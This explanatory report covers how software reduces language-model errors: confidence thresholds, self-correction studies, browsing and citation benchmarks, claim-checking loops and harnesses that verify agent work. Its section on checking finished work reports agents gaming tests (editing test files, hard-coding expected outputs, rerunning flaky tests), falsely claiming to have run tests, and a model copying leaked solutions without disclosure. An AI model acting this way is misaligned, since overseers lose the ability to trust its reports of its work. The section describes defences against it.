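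A better score or a stronger model reduces this loss. The system can also look for more evidence before abstaining, as *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) does for questions about images. When the model is uncertain of its answer, the software collects further evidence from the image and abstains only if that evidence fails to confirm the answer.

### Training the score and keeping the gate

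A developer who controls the weights can train the model to produce a better score. The confidence training described in the previous section rewards calibration, but a gate depends more on ranking, so Luo and colleagues reward ranking. They pool 1,536 answers and sort them by stated confidence. Right answers gain points and wrong answers lose them, with more points at stake for answers ranked as more confident. In a pool of five, the most confident answer would gain or lose 2.28 points and the least confident 0.20. The model therefore scores best by being confident only when it is likely to be right.

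The comparison used Qwen2.5-7B. On questions like those in training, the 10% of answers with the highest confidence were right 66.0% of the time with the ranking reward, 53.5% with the calibration reward and 45.5% with a reward for right answers only. On six tests with unfamiliar questions, the figures were 62.0%, 53.5% and 52.6%, so only the ranking reward improved on the original model, which scored 59.1%.

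Training with the ranking reward gave a calibration error of 0.24 on familiar questions, compared with 0.05 for the calibration reward. A developer can't apply Chow's rule directly to such poorly calibrated confidence scores and has to set the threshold from graded answers. The scores would also mislead a user who reads "90% sure", so the software should convert each score to a measured accuracy before showing it.

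Training can also teach a model to judge its answer after giving it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that withholding answers whose confidence fell below a threshold raised accuracy on the remaining questions by 10 percentage points, while the system still answered more than 80% of all questions. The model often gave confident answers to unanswerable questions but then rated those answers as low-confidence, even though its training had included no such questions. A gate could withhold answers with low ratings.

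Training the score makes the most sense when the developer has many questions whose answers software can check, and when sampling ten answers to each question would take too much compute. It also helps application developers who see only the model's text, since they can read a stated confidence but can't fit a probe. If a developer has access to the internal activity but doesn't want to retrain the model, a probe or a small program like the one for unanswerable questions takes less compute to try first.

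The threshold should usually stay outside the model, even when training has improved the score. A hospital and a quiz app could then use the same weights with different thresholds. The hospital could withhold every answer that has less than a 95% chance of being right, while the quiz app could show anything above 50%. If the hospital later hires more staff to answer the withheld questions, it can raise its threshold the same day.

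## Tools that check the model's answers

Unlike a reject option, a check that uses evidence from outside the model can catch errors that the model makes with confidence, and it can correct an answer instead of only withholding it. The software might search the web, look up a name in a database, run a program or rerun a set of tests. Asking the model to reread its own answer is simpler, but it adds no new facts to the context.

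Churchill describes a mistake that shows the difference. In August 2026 his company's news filter picked out an Anthropic announcement about a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The next check rejected the story as probably invented, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser sounded too odd. Opening the announcement's web page was enough to show it was real.

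### Asking the model to look again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. A model answered a question, wrote a critique of its answer, and answered again with the critique in its context. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and type of question | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
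|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Reviewing lowered accuracy in every row. The researchers tried several wordings of the review request on two other models, and none helped. They concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking a model to look for problems could push it to switch to one of them.

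A review has to be quite accurate before it helps. Suppose a model gets a share $p$ of questions right. The review corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Accuracy afterward is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)\,r,$$

which is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For GPT-4 on school mathematics, the right-hand side is 95.5/4.5, or about 21, so the review would have to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The better the model, the more important it is to avoid false alarms. The critic's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) is meant to prevent them by having the critic flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake.

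Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. In some of them, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right, so $s$ was zero. When Huang and colleagues used this method, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so replacing each wrong first answer with up to two random guesses among the other four would raise the score to 87.9%.

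Other gains disappeared in fairer comparisons. Having three copies of a model debate their answers raised accuracy on school mathematics from 76.7% to 83.0%. The debate used nine responses per question, and taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. On a writing task, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. With those instructions in the first prompt, the score was 81.8 without review and 75.1 with it.

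### Whose mistake is it?

Models seem to have more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models could correct reasoning once they knew where the error was. According to a summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), models of the time couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

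Models also correct an error less often when it appears in their own output than when the same error comes from a user. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measured it at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models and notes that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%.

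"Wait" contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that they rarely did so because their training included few examples of a writer noticing a mistake and taking it back. A developer can also get around the blind spot by presenting the answer to the model in a new conversation as someone else's work. The model is then more likely to find the error, though it still has only its own knowledge to check against.

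### Does this hold for reasoning models?

Reasoning models learn during training to check their work. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning teaches its models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes before they answer. The 2023 results therefore don't apply directly to reasoning models, and that paper's title is out of date as a general claim.

Medical tests support this. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. They say written reasoning lets models detect their own errors. It may also prevent errors, as it did when models worked through a prime number question before answering. The comparison can't separate the two effects. Physicians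 attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge, so better reasoning could reduce hallucinations further.

Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the context. It might lead a model to withdraw a birthday it invented, but not to give the right one.

### The same models with and without browsing

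The GPT-5 system card shows how much an outside source can help. In FActScore, one of the tests it uses, the model writes biographies of notable people. OpenAI's scores below are the shares of factual claims that were false with browsing off and with browsing on.

| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing cut the error rate by a factor of about four for both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, so it still helped the newer model despite that model's better memory. In a biography with 50 claims, o3 would make about 12 false claims without browsing and three with it. gpt-5-thinking would make about two false claims per biography without browsing and about one in every two biographies with it.

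Comparing the same model with browsing on and off isolates the effect of browsing fairly well, because the weights stay the same. Comparing o3 with gpt-5-thinking can't isolate the effect of honesty training, because the two models may also differ in pretraining and in how they reason, and OpenAI trained the newer one to browse more effectively. The tests with missing images have the same limitation.

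The older model was also an unusually weak baseline. GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which don't reason at length before answering, both scored below 7% on FActScore without browsing, while o4-mini scored 37.7%. Part of the fall from 24.2% to 3.7% may therefore come from fixing a problem in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

The grader also relied on the web, so a wrong page could mislead both the grader and the model, and the figures with browsing on may be slightly too low. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims was 82% lower than o3's on FActScore and 65% lower on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. For the conversation-style prompts, OpenAI compared a similar automatic grader with people, and they agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader had usually been better at spotting errors.

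### HalluHard

Information about well-known people is easy to find with a search engine. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more obscure information. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims.

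For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge checks up to five claims from each answer. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one fails the whole answer. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

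| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot on average, but it didn't improve GPT-5.2-thinking's answers about law or Claude's answers about programming. Later reports put GPT-5.4-Thinking at 46.8% and the open model GLM-5.2 at 74.8% without search. The paper covers neither model, so these scores may not be directly comparable.

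Even a true statement counts as a hallucination here if the cited page doesn't support it, so these rates don't measure how often the models said something false. Without search, a model has to cite from memory, which is hard even when it knows the fact.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making models describe real ones correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, so some of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources that were easier to read.

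In the same test, reasoning without search gave mixed results. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at the medium one and 25.7% at the highest, so more reasoning didn't always help. Claude stayed near 45% at all three settings tested, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. On medical guidelines, where the answer depends on what a particular document recommends, GPT-5.2's rate was about the same with reasoning (74.0%) and without it (72.7%), while search lowered it to 48.8%.

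### A claim-checking loop, step by step

Software can use the same kind of checking to correct an answer before the user sees it. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant, "The landlord has to give 60 days' notice, except for monthly leases," and cites a housing guide. A claim-checking loop would work like this:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The software opens the cited guide and searches for other sources.
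3. It selects the passages that seem most relevant to each claim.
4. A model compares the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it.
5. If they don't, the chatbot revises or withdraws the claim, and the software checks the new version.

The first four steps follow the judge in HalluHard, which can run up to five rounds of searches for each claim and open the full text of a few sources per round.

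Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. If one claim becomes "the landlord has to give 60 days' notice" and loses its exception, the checker may reject a correct answer. It may also approve an answer whose exception is wrong, because it never checked the exception.

The search may miss the right passage. An older checker called SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. HalluHard's judge reads more but keeps only about 1,500 words of evidence, so it can also miss an exception elsewhere in the document.

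Comparing the claim with the source is often the hardest step. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper existed would have approved the claim.

To measure the judge's accuracy, two people checked more than 120 claims about research papers by hand, which took around ten hours. The judge matched their joint verdict for 97.0% of claims on whether the source existed, but for 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. SAFE matched their verdict on support for 81.8% of claims.

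Even this error rate causes problems when most claims are true. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the checker misjudges 12% of the true claims and 12% of the false ones. It will flag about 9 false claims and 11 true ones. Deleting everything it flags would lower the share of false claims from 10% to 1.5%, but most of the deleted claims would be true. The software should therefore treat "no support found" as a reason to search again or add a warning, and delete a claim only when a source contradicts it.

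The revision can introduce errors too. A chatbot told that its guide doesn't mention 60 days may write "30 days" and keep the same citation. The last step therefore has to include another check, with a limit on the number of rounds and an instruction to withdraw the claim if no revision passes.

It is better to run the checking loop before the conversation continues, because errors can carry over into later answers. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones. Hallucination rates also rose over the conversation in subjects that required citations, but programming answers improved, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

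### Legal research tools

Several companies sell legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026) reports that legal AI tools still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. This range probably comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study of leading legal research tools that also supplied most of HalluHard's legal questions. The products may have improved since then, but in HalluHard about a third of the legal claims from both models with search were unsupported.

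Searching a database of court rulings can catch an invented case, but checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading the ruling. Even an accurate summary of the ruling can mislead if the decision comes from another jurisdiction or a higher court has since overturned it. To catch an overturned decision, the tool would also have to retrieve the later ruling, which the original doesn't mention.

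As with other citations, a misread ruling is harder to catch than an invented one. Tools can help by showing the exact passage next to each claim, so the lawyer doesn't have to search a long ruling for it.

### Looking up names and running code

Checks are more reliable when a list or a program can settle the question. For example, public registries list the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 responses each and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist. The best of these models did about as well as the best model of 2024. A program can look up every name in a registry before it installs anything, so users don't have to wait for models to improve.

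The lookup shows only that a package exists. Someone may have registered a name that models often invent and put harmful code there, so a cautious developer would allow only packages from an approved list. A real package may also lack the function that the model wants to use. HalluHard gives the example of `pandas.read_jsonl`, which doesn't exist in the popular pandas package. Running the code exposes this error immediately. A short program can also check a model's answer about how many letters a word has.

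Code that runs can still give the wrong result. If a model calculates a loan payment with the yearly interest rate where the formula needs the monthly one, the program will finish without an error. Running the code rules out arithmetic mistakes, but not mistakes in how the model set up the calculation.

### Checking that the work is finished

When a model works as an agent, its last message is often a report such as "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." A harness, the program that gives the agent its files and tools, doesn't have to rely on this report. It can run the tests itself:

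1. It copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment.
2. It restores the original test files, in case the agent edited them.
3. It runs the tests, including some that the agent has never seen.
4. It accepts the work only if the tests pass, and otherwise returns the failures to the agent.

The hidden tests matter because an agent can pass the visible ones without doing the job. If the tests for a calendar program check five dates, the agent could write code that only returns the expected results for those five. Testing a few new dates would expose this.

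Some tests pass or fail at random. Suppose one fails half the time because of a fault the agent didn't fix. The agent may run it until it passes and then report success. If the harness requires five passes in a row, the chance the fault goes undetected is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

Rerunning the tests checks the agent's work but not its account of how it did the work. If the agent falsely says that it ran the tests and the code happens to be correct, the tests will still pass. Only a log of the agent's actions can expose the false statement. Passing tests also can't show that the agent copied a leaked solution, as Mythos 5.1 often did without saying so.

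The harness can also fail correct code, for example when its fresh environment lacks a library that the program needs. The error message should identify the missing library, because an agent that sees only "tests failed" may start changing code that was already right.

This kind of check works well for software because developers often have tests already. For a market report, a harness can confirm that the file exists, the links open and the figures in the table add up, but it can't easily test whether the conclusions follow. They need a claim-checking loop or a human reader.

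### What the model still has to do

The model has to decide when to search unless the software searches every time. Fan and colleagues found that models often guess when they should look something up. They asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training text, which encourages a guess.

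A model that searches only when a name is completely unfamiliar would therefore skip many of the searches it needs most. This resembles the earlier case where Claude recognized Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write. Training can help, and GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more on obscure items when it reasoned first. A developer can also require a search for questions on certain topics, such as prices, court rulings or drug doses, even when the model wouldn't have searched on its own.

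The model then has to report what it found. *Calling the AI bluff*, a small September 2026 test by the online marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, gave 16 models the text of web pages and asked for specific details. Some of the details were missing, but the page contained something similar, such as an old price instead of the current one. Without a warning, the models filled in a missing detail 70.7% of the time. An instruction to leave missing fields empty and not guess reduced this to 20.2%. The best two models made one such mistake in about 36 attempts, and the worst made 19.

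The test ran only once, so small differences between models mean little. Its score counts only pages where the detail was missing, so a model that left every field empty would get a perfect score. Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported claims to summaries, guards against this by also reporting the share of articles that each model summarizes properly.

Software can catch some false reports by checking whether the value the model returned appears on the page. But if the page says "Was $493.00" and the model reports $493.00 as the current price, the error would pass this check because the number is on the page. To avoid the error, the model has to understand that "was" means the price has changed.
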